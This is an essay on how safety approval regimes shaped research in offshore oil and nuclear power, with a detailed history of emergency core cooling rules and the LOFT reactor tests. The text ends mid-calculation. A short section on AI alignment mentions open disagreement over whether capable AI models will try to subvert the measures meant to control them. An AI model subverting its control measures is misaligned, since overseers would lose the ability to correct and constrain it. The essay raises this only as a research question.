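# How certification and licensing shaped safety research in aviation, nuclear power and cars, and what this suggests for AI alignment

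## How approval requirements create research

Safety approval is the process by which a government, or an agency acting for it, decides whether a hazardous product may go into use. The firm seeking approval, called the applicant, has to supply the evidence. In aviation and the car industry the process ends in certification, a formal finding that a product meets stated safety requirements. In nuclear power it ends in a licence. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary engineering work such as calculations and routine tests. But sometimes nobody yet knows how the fuel, the software or the structure behaves in the relevant conditions, and someone has to do research to find out. For this reason engineers have deliberately overheated reactor fuel, devised rules for testing flight software, and set off gas explosions inside full-size mock-ups of oil platform modules.

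### Who can refuse permission

The central approval in aviation is the type certificate, which covers a design. The Federal Aviation Administration issues or withholds it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in the European Union. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

A nuclear licence depends on the operator and the site as well as the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants licences in the United States, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does so in Great Britain. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the chief nuclear inspector decides whether to grant a licence. If the assessors find shortfalls, the applicant gets a chance to fix them. If that fails, the inspector can refuse the licence, giving reasons. The applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask for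 a review of the process or go to court.

ONR can grant the licence well before construction, based on the organisation and the site. It then sets hold points, where work stops until ONR has accepted a further safety submission. These typically come before the first structural concrete is poured for a building important to nuclear safety, before fuel arrives for commissioning, and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. An unanswered technical question can therefore stop a project at several points, and each hold point is in effect a deadline for answering it.

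Under European type approval, a national authority must approve a representative car before the manufacturer may sell the model. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards. They still need evidence to support that certification, but they do not have to persuade a regulator before the first sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate and order a recall afterward.

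In every sector, applicants also need to know what the regulator will accept as proof that a product meets a requirement. An accepted method is called a means of compliance. It may be a test procedure, a calculation method, or an industry standard. Once the regulator has accepted one, later applicants can use it without justifying it again.

### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

Prescriptive safety rules specify the solution, while goal-based rules specify only the aim. Peter Wilkinson, an offshore safety official in the Australian government, illustrated both with British factory law in *Safety Cases* (2002). His prescriptive example was the Power Press Regulations 1965. Once anyone had set a press's tools, the regulations banned its use until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. His goal-based example was the Factories Act 1961, which required secure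 fencing for "every dangerous part of machinery" but left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. ONR describes goal-based duties as qualitative, usually with some test of reasonableness, and usually leaving the operator free to choose its approach.

Under the usual British test, the operator must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. Tony Barrell, who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, explained the test in a conference paper, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). He wrote that the operator may weigh a risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, and need not act where these are so disproportionate to the risk that no one could reasonably expect it to. The operator bears the burden of proof.

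The choice between prescriptive and goal-based rules determines who has to do the research. Whoever writes a prescriptive rule must already know which inspection, wall thickness or temperature limit is safe, and the applicant only has to comply. A goal-based rule shifts much of that work to the applicant, who must find a solution and give reasons to believe it meets the goal.

In practice regulators mix the two. Wilkinson noted that many people credited the power press rules and their effective enforcement with a dramatic fall in accidents, and he doubted that the rules would have done as well without active inspectors. He also pointed out that a goal-based system produces prescriptions too. Once the regulator accepts an operator's account of how it will control a hazard, the operator commits an offence by working in any other way.

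### Where safety cases came from

Under a goal-based rule, the applicant needs to set out its reasoning. In Britain it does this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

Safety cases began in nuclear licensing. Britain created its nuclear inspectorate after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). Safety cases were formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Wilkinson links them to that year's Nuclear Installations Act, which requires every plant to have a licence, and to a standard licence condition that the operator produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed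 28 workers in 1974 and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976. From 1984, British chemical manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major hazards.

Offshore oil regulation meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. When the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in December 1965, killing thirteen people, Britain had no substantive offshore safety law, only a licence clause under which the minister had told operators to follow an industry code. Parliament passed an Act in 1971 so that officials could write detailed regulations. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how slowly this went. Eleven sets of regulations appeared between 1972 and 1980, and the rules on well control came last, when platforms were already producing oil from some of the North Sea's largest fields. The officials were trying to prescribe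 solutions for an industry that knew more than they did and kept changing its technology.

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, concluded that night-shift workers had tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its relief line. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the inquiry for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, summarised Cullen's complaint that the regulations imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, lagged behind the technology, and encouraged firms to put compliance ahead of wider safety. Paterson adds that Cullen thought prescriptive rules were poorly suited to dangers that arise when components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. Cullen recommended that every installation have a safety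 case, though he still wanted detailed rules in some areas.

The offshore scheme was stricter than the one for chemical plants. Barrell explained that a chemical manufacturer's report only had to give information, whereas an offshore operator had to show that its arrangements were adequate, and HSE then had to accept or reject the demonstration. The 1992 regulations made it unlawful to operate without an accepted safety case once a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995.

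HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. The risk finding deserves some caution, since HSE was judging its own regulations and took the figures from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. The survey of managers is perhaps better evidence, because outside researchers carried it out. Nine of the 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, though many managers complained of paperwork.

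### From a claim to a research question

Approval requirements lead to research in a fairly regular way. The applicant makes a safety claim, and the regulator asks for evidence. When either of them notices that some of the evidence is missing or weak, somebody does research to fill the gap. If the regulator trusts the result, it may accept the method developed in that research as a means of compliance. Sometimes the research shows that the requirement was too lax or too strict, and the regulator changes the rule. New claims then have to meet the new rule, and the process repeats.

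The layout of a safety case helps expose gaps in the evidence. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for the regulator's inspectors, calls for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. One sample claim is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive material, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence for this might include calculations, experimental results, operating experience, and reports showing that a computer code gives sound predictions. Early in a design, the safety case consists mostly of intentions and claims, but each claim should have its evidence by the time the plant operates.

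Take a simplified case for an imaginary oil platform, with an invented figure for the pressure.

- **Top claim:** people in the platform's refuge will survive a gas explosion in the module next door.
- **Subclaim on the load:** the explosion will put no more than 1 bar of pressure on the wall between the module and the refuge.
- **Subclaim on the strength:** the wall will hold at 1 bar.

The applicant can support the strength subclaim with a structural calculation and a test on a sample of the wall. For the load subclaim it has only a computer model, which nobody has ever checked against pressures measured during an explosion in a full-size module.

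The gap in the safety case narrows the question of whether the platform is safe to something a test can answer: what peak pressure does a gas cloud produce when it burns in a full-size module crowded with pipes and vessels, and how far is that from the model's prediction? The applicant also knows in advance what each result would mean. Pressures well below 1 bar would support the subclaim, while higher pressures would force the applicant to strengthen the wall, change the module, or give up the claim.

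Engineers in the North Sea faced much the same gap after Piper Alpha. Tolloczko and Selby (1995) wrote in *Blast and Fire Engineering Project for Topside Structures Phase 2* that designers had difficulty guarding against explosions and fires because the loads were "ill-defined". The project set off full-scale explosions and fires to collect the missing data and check the computer models then in use. Its explosion rig was a steel structure up to 28 metres long, 12 metres wide and 8 metres high, with steel obstacles inside.

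*BFETS Phase 3a*, a project summary from the Fire and Blast Information Group (FABIG), reports that some layouts produced high explosion pressures and that water sprays already running at ignition reduced them significantly. HSE then began further work on what caused the high pressures and how to lower them, for example by leaving the module's sides more open. These two rounds of tests showed that designing a platform to withstand the worst possible explosion was generally impractical. According to FABIG's *BFETS Phase 3b*, designers would instead have to consider the whole range of possible explosions, including those in which an uneven gas cloud fills only part of the module, and make the overall risk as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers later used the test data to derive design pressures for main structures and barriers, and HSE published this work as *Response spectra for explosion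 resistant design and assessment*.

The law didn't have to change during all this, because it set a goal and didn't specify an explosion pressure that test results could contradict. When a regulator writes a number or a calculation method into a rule, conflicting results call the rule itself into question, as happened in the American dispute over emergency cooling for reactors.

Many safety gaps can be fixed without research. Wilkinson describes an operator that, while preparing its safety case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and modified the platform for about £6 million. Other gaps do need research. Vielvoye reported that Cullen recommended studies to make seabed valves, which can cut a platform off from its pipelines, cheaper and more reliable, rather than calling for an immediate requirement to fit them. In the meantime, operators would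 have to show that they had made adequate provision against the pipeline hazard.

The cycle also depends on somebody wanting to find the gaps. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 service personnel, even though it had a safety case. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, criticised safety cases written to show that an aircraft is safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe. ONR reproduces his list of failings in safety cases as a warning to its inspectors. People who write a safety case assuming that a system is safe are unlikely to report missing evidence, so nobody commissions research to fill the gap.

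### The question for AI

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, have borrowed the safety case from the older industries, partly to help them choose what to study. In 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. It planned to write safety case sketches, which are incomplete cases that show which claims still lack evidence.

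The explosion engineers had an advantage over AI researchers because they could build a steel module, fill it with gas and measure the pressure. AISI listed more basic disagreements among AI researchers, including whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and whether people can still supervise systems that outperform them. Missing evidence is harder to turn into an experiment when researchers disagree about whether the hazard exists. We therefore need to know which conditions made approval requirements a good guide to research on aircraft, reactors and cars, and whether frontier AI meets them.

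## Emergency core cooling: experiments to test a licensing rule

In the late 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was licensing large reactors that relied on an emergency cooling system nobody had tested in a working reactor. In 1971 small experiments cast doubt on the system. The AEC responded with a rule that told applicants how to calculate whether the system would work, and American engineers spent much of the next decade finding out how inaccurate that calculation was.

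### What happens when a large pipe breaks

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it stays liquid at around 600°F. Pumps push the water into the reactor vessel through pipes called cold legs. It flows down through the downcomer, a gap just inside the vessel wall, then up past tens of thousands of fuel rods and out through the hot legs to the steam generators. Each rod is a thin metal tube, called the cladding, filled with uranium oxide pellets.

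A loss-of-coolant accident is a leak or pipe break that drains the reactor's cooling water. For a large break, designers assumed that a cold leg breaks completely and water pours from both ends, because they thought this would be the hardest test of the emergency cooling. This scenario became a design basis accident, which a plant must be shown to withstand before it can get a licence.

During the first stage, called blowdown, pressure collapses, much of the water flashes into steam, and the flow through the core reverses as water rushes towards the break. Control rods shut down the chain reaction, but the pellets still hold heat from normal operation, and radioactive decay adds more. Within about a second, a film of steam insulates the hottest fuel rods, and their cladding heats up quickly as the pellets' stored heat spreads outwards.

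The emergency system then has to get water back to the fuel. Pumps inject some of it, but most of the early supply comes from accumulators, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen that empty by themselves once the reactor's pressure has fallen far enough. This water must first refill the bottom of the vessel, against a flow of steam that may carry it out of the break. It can then rise through the core, where steam and droplets cool the rods before the rising water reaches them. When liquid wets the cladding, the cladding's temperature drops to the boiling point within seconds, which engineers call a quench.

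Before anyone had tested a large break in a reactor, specialists expected the cladding temperature to jump in the first seconds, keep climbing slowly because of decay heat, and peak only once water was rising through the core (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989, *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*).

### Doubts from a nine-inch core

Until the late 1960s the AEC treated the containment building as the last independent barrier against a release of radiation. In 1967 a task force reported that a melting core could breach it in some severe accidents. *Seventies*, an unsigned history of reactor safety in that decade, explains that the AEC then turned to preventing such accidents, and so to emergency cooling. Its staff had very little experimental evidence on the subject. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but poor management, design changes and limited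 funding kept delaying it, and the agency diverted safety money to a different type of reactor, the fast breeder.

Early in 1971, engineers in Idaho ran tests in a much smaller rig called Semiscale. They heated a nine-inch simulated core with electricity, let the water escape, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it went out through the simulated break without reaching the core.

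The Semiscale tests showed that the AEC had no good evidence that emergency cooling would work in a real plant. They did not establish that it would fail, because Semiscale was arguably a poor imitation of a power reactor, as *Seventies* acknowledges. On 29 June 1971 the agency published interim criteria that took effect immediately, citing new information from industry and from Semiscale, according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). In practice the criteria capped the heat a reactor could generate, which would force some utilities to run their plants at reduced power.

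*Seventies* attributes the AEC's haste to a wish to settle the matter quietly, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, attacked the criteria, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its reservations. A licensing board said it lacked the information to approve new plants. In November 1971 the AEC opened a formal rulemaking. The hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half, producing a transcript of more than 22,000 pages.

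### The limits and Appendix K

The final rule, adopted at the end of 1973, has two parts. One limits what may happen to the core, and the other, Appendix K, specifies how to calculate what would happen.

The best-known limit is 2,200°F for peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature reached anywhere on the metal tubes. The AEC's staff lowered it from an interim 2,300°F because of experiments on how zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, turns brittle. Oxidation may not exceed 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, according to the current US federal regulations (eCFR). OECD's *LOCA Criteria Basis and Test Methodology* explains that both limits exist because brittle cladding can fail and interfere with the cooling of the core. Three further criteria cover hydrogen, changes in the shape of the core, and long-term cooling.

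Appendix K makes the calculation deliberately pessimistic:

- The reactor has been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power.
- Radioactive decay produces 20 per cent more heat than the industry's 1971 standard gave.
- Once the steam film has formed on part of a rod during blowdown, normal boiling may not return there until blowdown ends, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.
- After a cold-leg break, all emergency water injected during the period when steam could sweep it out of the vessel counts as lost.
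- While water rises through the core at less than one inch per second, only steam cools the rods.

The fourth assumption was that something like the Semiscale result would happen in every plant. An applicant therefore had to show that the calculated temperature stayed under 2,200°F using these assumptions, rather than predict what would happen in a real accident. This gave applicants a way to comply, and the regulator could go on licensing plants without resolving the scientific question.

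Research still had to find out whether the calculation gave a safe answer, and by how much. Pessimistic assumptions make the answer safe only if the calculation hasn't missed something that outweighs them all. Nobody knew the size of any safety margin, which mattered to utilities whose reactors could have run at higher power without the rule.

The hearings also influenced what the government studied. *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*, a paper from the late 1970s by Bennett, Tong and Murley, says that safety reports analysed some 47 kinds of event that could start an accident. Researchers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, were giving most of their attention to one of these, the loss-of-coolant accident. The paper gives the hearings as a main reason, along with the severity of the accident. It also describes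 two families of computer code, one for licensing, with the rule's pessimistic assumptions built in, and another meant to be realistic. The NRC needed a reactor in which it could cause an accident so that it could compare the results of either kind of code with what actually happened.

### A reactor built to lose its water

The AEC originally planned the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, for a single meltdown. Under the plan, from early 1962, it would run a small reactor at full power, take away its cooling and let it melt, to show that a containment building would hold in the radioactive material. As emergency cooling became central to plant safety, one meltdown came to look less useful than a series of accidents that the cooling system was supposed to stop. The AEC changed LOFT's mission in 1967, and designers added more elaborate emergency cooling in 1969. This history comes from OECD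 LOFT Project (1990), a summary by the international group that paid for LOFT's last years.

The new objectives were to test the calculation methods, measure the safety margins, and find any "unexpected events" in how the plant or its safety systems responded. Tests without nuclear heat began in 1976, and the first nuclear test followed in December 1978, five years after the AEC adopted the rule.

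LOFT was a working pressurised water reactor that produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,000 or more in a commercial plant. The designers shrank the volumes of the main components roughly in proportion to power, so that events would unfold in the same order and at about the same speed as in a large plant. The OECD group put the scale at 1:50. One working loop, with a steam generator and two pumps, represented the three undamaged loops of a four-loop plant. A second loop had valves that opened quickly to simulate the break, and a dummy pump and steam generator. The core held 1,300 fuel rods of commercial type, about half the usual length, compared with 39,372 rods at the Zion plant in Illinois.

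It cost about $50 million a year to run, almost regardless of how many tests the engineers carried out. They completed 44 experiments in nine years, many of them on accidents other than large breaks, including small breaks. Across the six large-break tests with nuclear heat, they raised the power in steps and varied how the pumps ran, which turned out to matter a great deal.

| Test | Power | Coolant pumps | Highest measured cladding temperature | Prediction |
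|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2, December 1978 | 25 MW | Kept running | 960°F (789 K) | Missed the early cooling |
| L2-3, May 1979 | 36.7 MW | Kept running | 1,190°F (914 K) | From 9°F too low to 1,035°F too high |
| L2-5, June 1982 | 36 MW | Stopped almost at once | 1,480°F (1,077 K) | 1,490°F (1,082 K) |
| LP-02-6, October 1983 | 46 MW | Switched off, slowed normally | 1,050°F (840 K) in the reflooding stage | Too hot after the first seconds |
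| LP-LB-1, February 1984 | 49.3 MW | Stopped almost at once | 1,810°F (1,261 K) | About 110°F too low, in a corrected calculation made afterwards |
| LP-FP-1, December 1984 | 37 MW | Stopped almost at once | 1,720°F (1,210 K) | No useful comparison, because water leaked in early |

Unlike the others, the last test was meant to study the release of radioactive material, so engineers held back the emergency water until fuel rods burst. Of the other five, LP-LB-1 was the hottest. It followed British licensing assumptions, with 70 per cent of the accumulator water and half the pumped water used in LP-02-6. Its cladding still stayed almost 400°F below the limit.

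*Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) compared the test with six calculations. The cladding reached a measured peak of 1,190°F, and five of the calculations came within about 220°F of that. The sixth used the NRC's Water Reactor Evaluation Model (WREM), which followed the licensing approach. It predicted a peak of roughly 2,220°F, which was about 1,035°F too high and just over the legal limit.

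LOFT also eased the concern that had started the dispute, since only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break. The best evidence came by accident, from an aborted first attempt at LP-FP-1 in which the protection system injected water directly into the downcomer and the bottom of the vessel. If steam had been sweeping away much of the water in the other tests, this direct route should have filled the bottom of the vessel sooner. It took about 31 seconds, much the same as in those tests.

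### Cooling that nobody had predicted

In L2-2, the first nuclear test, the cladding began to heat up as predicted. After about five and a half seconds it unexpectedly cooled again, and the whole core quenched well before any accumulator water had entered the system.

Modro and colleagues attribute this to a few seconds in which more water entered the vessel than left it. At first the water reaching the break was below its boiling point, and it poured out fast. After about 3.4 seconds it began to boil on the way out, which cut the mass escaping each second. Meanwhile, the pumps were still driving water from the undamaged loop, which was below its boiling point, into the vessel. The surplus ran down the downcomer and up through the core, wetting the rods from the bottom.

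The later tests changed the pumps to check this explanation. When power fails, heavy flywheels normally keep a reactor's pumps turning for a while. In LP-02-6 the flywheels kept the pumps turning, about 135 kg of extra water entered the vessel, and the lower two-thirds of the core quenched. In L2-5 the engineers disconnected the flywheels, only about 9 kg of extra water entered, and the early quench from below did not occur. LP-LB-1 gave the same result. In LP-FP-1, however, the quench occurred even with the flywheels disconnected, partly because the pumps had been running faster beforehand.

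In L2-2, L2-3 and LP-02-6, early cooling removed about 60 per cent of the heat stored in the fuel before the emergency water reached the core. Appendix K ignored this benefit because it did not allow for a return to normal boiling during blowdown. L2-5 was therefore a fairer test of the rule, and the engineers had designed it to check whether the rule's assumptions were still pessimistic without early cooling.

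The realistic code RELAP5 predicted the peak temperature in L2-5 to within 9°F. But it put that peak much too early, partly because it missed a second kind of cooling, in which water fell back into the top of the core. A code can closely predict the one number that the licence limits and still get the course of the accident wrong.

Some errors were easier to fix. For L2-3, analysts found that an older version of the code used a formula for the onset of the steam film that didn't suit LOFT's flow rates, and replacing the formula brought the calculation closer to the measurements. A more advanced code, TRAC, still didn't predict the early quench in LP-02-6.

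### Did the thermometers cool the fuel?

If the early quench was real, a large-break accident was much milder than the licensing calculation assumed. But the water might have quenched only the temperature sensors, or a patch of metal around them, and left the rest of the cladding hot. LOFT's engineers had welded 186 of these sensors, called thermocouples, to the outside of 76 fuel rods, and each one stuck out into the flow like a small cooling fin.

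The first check seemed to confirm this. Engineers at a support facility heated a solid electrical rod with external sensors, flooded it at high pressure, and repeated the test on a matching rod without them. The rod with external sensors quenched in about half the time.

But a solid electrical rod is a poor substitute for nuclear fuel. Its heat flows easily to the surface, so water has to remove much of the heat inside before it can wet the metal. In a nuclear rod, poorly conducting uranium oxide and a narrow gap slow the flow of heat from the pellets, so the thin cladding can quench while the inside is still hot. The engineers repeated the test with a rod called REBEKA, which had pellets, a gap and zirconium alloy cladding. It quenched from about 1,160°F in under three seconds, with or without external sensors.

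Twelve experiments at the Power Burst Facility, another Idaho test reactor, used real nuclear fuel. Each had four rods, two of them with sensors on the outside, and the rods quenched both with and without these sensors. In LOFT's own experiment LP-02-6, sensors at the centre of the fuel showed the same fall in temperature whether or not the rod also had external sensors, so the fuel itself had cooled, not just the external sensors.

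So the quench was real, but the worry was partly justified. At the Power Burst Facility, the external sensors lowered the peak temperature during blowdown by about 180 to 210°F. They also made rods quench too early in the slower reflooding stage, by as much as 20 seconds in LP-LB-1. Modro and colleagues had not settled on a correction for LOFT's readings. Adding the full 210°F to the peak in LP-LB-1, the hottest of the ordinary tests, would give about 2,020°F, which is still under the limit but leaves less than half the apparent margin.

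This work also showed that the agreement between Semiscale and the computer codes was weaker evidence than it had seemed. Before LOFT, both had indicated that the cladding would keep heating until water rose through the core, but neither could reproduce the early quench. To match LOFT's cladding temperatures with Semiscale's solid rods, operators would have had to draw heat out of them.

### What LOFT could not show

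A reactor scaled down in proportion to its power matches the full-size plant in some respects but not in others. LOFT's fuel produced as much heat per foot as Zion's, but its core was half as long and had only about a third of the flow per square foot. In LOFT, water falling back from above cooled some parts of the core before others, and Zion's core, with thirty times as many rods, might not behave the same way.

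The early quench was especially hard to scale up to full-size plants because it depended on a small difference between two large flows. Modro and colleagues considered it highly likely in plants with four cold legs, uncertain in those with three, and probably absent in those with two. The OECD group thought it would matter much less in full-size cores. British participants agreed, so they asked for LP-LB-1 to suppress it. The more optimistic view relied on calculations for commercial plants, but Modro and colleagues acknowledged that the codes of the time could not calculate the quench properly. On this evidence, Appendix K was right to give applicants no credit for it.

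LOFT could expose errors in the computer codes that engineers had to use for plants too large to test. The margins it measured helped justify the more realistic licensing calculations that the NRC allowed from 1988.

LOFT tested how hot the cladding would get, but not whether the rule's 2,200°F limit was right. That limit came from laboratory experiments on cladding. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation*, describe it as a stand-in for what regulators really wanted, a core that keeps a shape water can cool. They found that modern tests on heavily used fuel still heat it at 5°C (9°F) per second, a rate taken from the early studies of brittleness, although temperatures in a real accident would not follow that pattern. In LOFT's L2-3 test, for example, the hottest cladding gained more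 than 500°F in about four seconds.

Later research found new ways for cladding to turn brittle, and NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed revised criteria. A 2009 petition, reviewed in NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*, called the limit insufficiently cautious. Another petition, described in a Federal Register notice, asked the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on the number of fuel rods that may rupture.

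## Turning experiments into a licensing calculation

By the mid-1980s, LOFT and other test rigs had shown that a real large-break accident would probably be much milder than predicted by Appendix K, the licensing rule's deliberately pessimistic calculation. Utilities could make little use of this because the rule required the pessimistic assumptions regardless of the experimental results. Before utilities could get licensing credit for the research, the NRC had to change the rule, and engineers had to agree on how to state the possible error in a realistic calculation.

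### The 1988 rule

The amended rule appeared in the Federal Register (1988) on 16 September. It kept the 2,200°F limit on peak cladding temperature and the four other criteria, but gave applicants a second way to show that a plant met them. They could continue using Appendix K or submit a best-estimate calculation, which is a realistic prediction with its uncertainty stated. Applicants who chose the second option had to account for that uncertainty and show a "high probability" of staying within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough, the temperature that 95 per cent of possible outcomes would not exceed, but did not prescribe a method for calculating it.

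The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main argument was that safety margins exist to cover uncertainty, and the uncertainty had shrunk. The commission's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis* had 736 references. In *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1*, Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) cite an earlier study that indicates the size of the margin. Its analysts started with a licensing calculation and removed five pessimistic assumptions one after another, including those on decay heat and lost emergency water. The calculated peak temperature during reflooding fell by about 700°F.

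Money mattered too. Westinghouse reported that the loss-of-coolant analysis was restricting most of its 47 operating plants. The NRC estimated that a plant able to raise its power by 5 per cent would save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement electricity over its remaining life. The agency also expected some safety gains, because operators would have more freedom to arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons struck the reactor vessel. Neutrons make the vessel's steel brittle.

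One critic argued that the rule was illegal because it rested only on saving money, and saw nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that the limits and the required allowance for uncertainty still protected the public. It added that a large break was so unlikely that the choice of calculation had little effect on public risk. This second point is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it would also have been a reason to spend less on studying large breaks.

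Pessimistic calculations have the practical advantage of tolerating known errors. Research had shown that a heat-transfer formula on Appendix K's approved list, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, overestimated the cooling of hot rods in some conditions. The NRC took it off the list but let firms keep it in models they already used, because the other assumptions more than made up for the error. A firm lost this permission if changes to its model lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more. A best-estimate calculation has no such margin, so someone has to find and measure the important errors.

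### From test rigs to a full-size plant

The NRC set up a team from national laboratories, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a consulting firm to show that this was possible. The team's method, called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), has 14 steps. Applicants did not have to use it, and the NRC wanted it partly to check whatever methods they submitted.

The analysts begin by choosing one accident and one type of plant, since a computer code that works well for one accident may do badly on another. For the demonstration, they chose a large cold-leg break in a four-loop Westinghouse reactor. Experts then list the physical processes in the accident and rank them by their effect on the safety limit, producing a phenomena identification and ranking table. Before the rule change, Rohatgi, Saha and Chexal wrote in *Considerations for Realistic ECCS Evaluation Methodology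 for LWRs* that they knew of no study ranking the processes that governed the refilling and reflooding of the core.

Boyack and colleagues' table gave high ranks to the following:

- the flow out of the break
- the heat stored in the fuel
- the behaviour of the coolant pumps when steam mixes with the water
- emergency water bypassing the core and leaving through the break
- steam binding, in which droplets boil in the steam generators and the extra steam holds back the water rising through the core
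- nitrogen from the accumulators

Ranking made the work manageable because the team had to measure uncertainty only for the processes near the top. It also made the result depend on expert opinion. If the experts wrongly rank a process low, researchers may never study it closely enough to discover the mistake.

Next, the analysts freeze the code, which means they choose one version and stop changing it. The team chose version 14.3 of TRAC-PF1/MOD1. If programmers kept improving the code during the comparison with experiments, the measured errors would be those of an earlier version. The team also checked whether the frozen code could represent each important process, and found that it had no model for nitrogen dissolved in the accumulator water.

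The analysts then compare the code with two kinds of experiment. Some tests isolate one process, such as water flowing down past rising steam, while others, like LOFT, reproduce a whole accident. A code divides a reactor into cells and calculates average conditions in each, so the size of the cells can affect the answer. CSAU therefore requires analysts to divide the test rigs into cells the same way they divide the power plant.

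Comparing tests at several scales was essential for the bypass problem. The team had data from models of the downcomer at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths and one-fifth scale, and from a full-scale vessel in Germany. TRAC overestimated how much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel in the small rigs and underestimated it at full scale. Correcting the code using only the small rigs would therefore have made its prediction for a real plant worse.

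The German vessel belonged to the 2D/3D Program, which Germany, Japan and the United States ran jointly at a cost of about $500 million. *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) explains that a single full-scale facility to reproduce the entire accident would have been too expensive and technically impractical. Germany therefore built the full-scale vessel, Japan built two rigs to study the core, and the United States supplied instruments and tested TRAC against the results.

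In the full-scale tests, almost all the water injected next to the broken pipe went straight out through the break, but most of the water injected farther away reached the bottom of the vessel. The bottom filled before the pressure had finished falling, which eliminated a possible 180°F of heating during the refill stage. These tests were much better evidence about a real plant than the Semiscale tests that started the dispute in 1971.

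Most of these results came after the rule. When the NRC adopted it, the engineers had completed only one full-scale bypass test, and a commenter objected to going ahead without the others. The NRC answered that the completed test had shown more margin than the tests on small rigs, and that applicants would have to allow for any remaining uncertainty.

### The demonstration

To find the uncertainty in the blowdown peak, the team varied seven inputs, including how well the fuel conducted heat, how unevenly the core produced it, and how fast water escaped through the break. They took the range for each input from experiments, manufacturing tolerances and the condition of the fuel at different ages. They treated every value within a range as equally likely, because the literature gave no reason to prefer another distribution.

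The team used 184 calculated points instead of running TRAC for every possible combination of inputs. Of these, 22 changed one input from its normal value, 98 changed two, 57 changed three and 7 changed four. The team then fitted a response surface, a simpler formula that estimates the peak temperature for any combination of inputs. A computer drew 50,000 random combinations and put each through the formula. For blowdown, the average peak was 1,162°F, and 95 per cent of results were at or below 1,447°F.

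Five other effects had been too expensive to sample, or lay outside what the code could model properly. The team made a separate estimate for each and added it as a fixed correction, called a bias. Boyack and colleagues give the corrections for each of the three temperature peaks in the accident:

| | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value from sampling | 1,447°F | 1,399°F | 1,336°F |
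| Hottest flow channel | +63 | +25 | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | none | +18 | +18 |
| Error in a heat-transfer formula | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Steam binding | none | −9 | +106 |
| Emergency water bypass | none | −34 | −34 |
| **95% value with biases** | **1,557°F** | **1,483°F** | **1,572°F** |

The highest value, 1,572°F, was 628°F below the limit. The corrections, mainly those for heat-transfer error and steam binding, moved the hottest part of the accident from blowdown to the second reflood peak. Better models could remove those two corrections, so the table also showed researchers roughly how many degrees they could gain by improving the code. The bypass correction was negative because TRAC was too pessimistic about bypass at full scale.

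### Fifty-nine runs

A response surface requires more code runs as the number of inputs grows, because analysts need to see how the inputs interact. Later analysts avoided response surfaces by using a formula named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. They gave every uncertain input a random value, ran the full code, and repeated the process.

Suppose that 95 per cent of all possible runs would give a peak temperature below some unknown value, T. A single random run then has a 0.95 chance of falling below T. The chance that all of 59 independent runs fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The chance that at least one reaches T or higher is therefore

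1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

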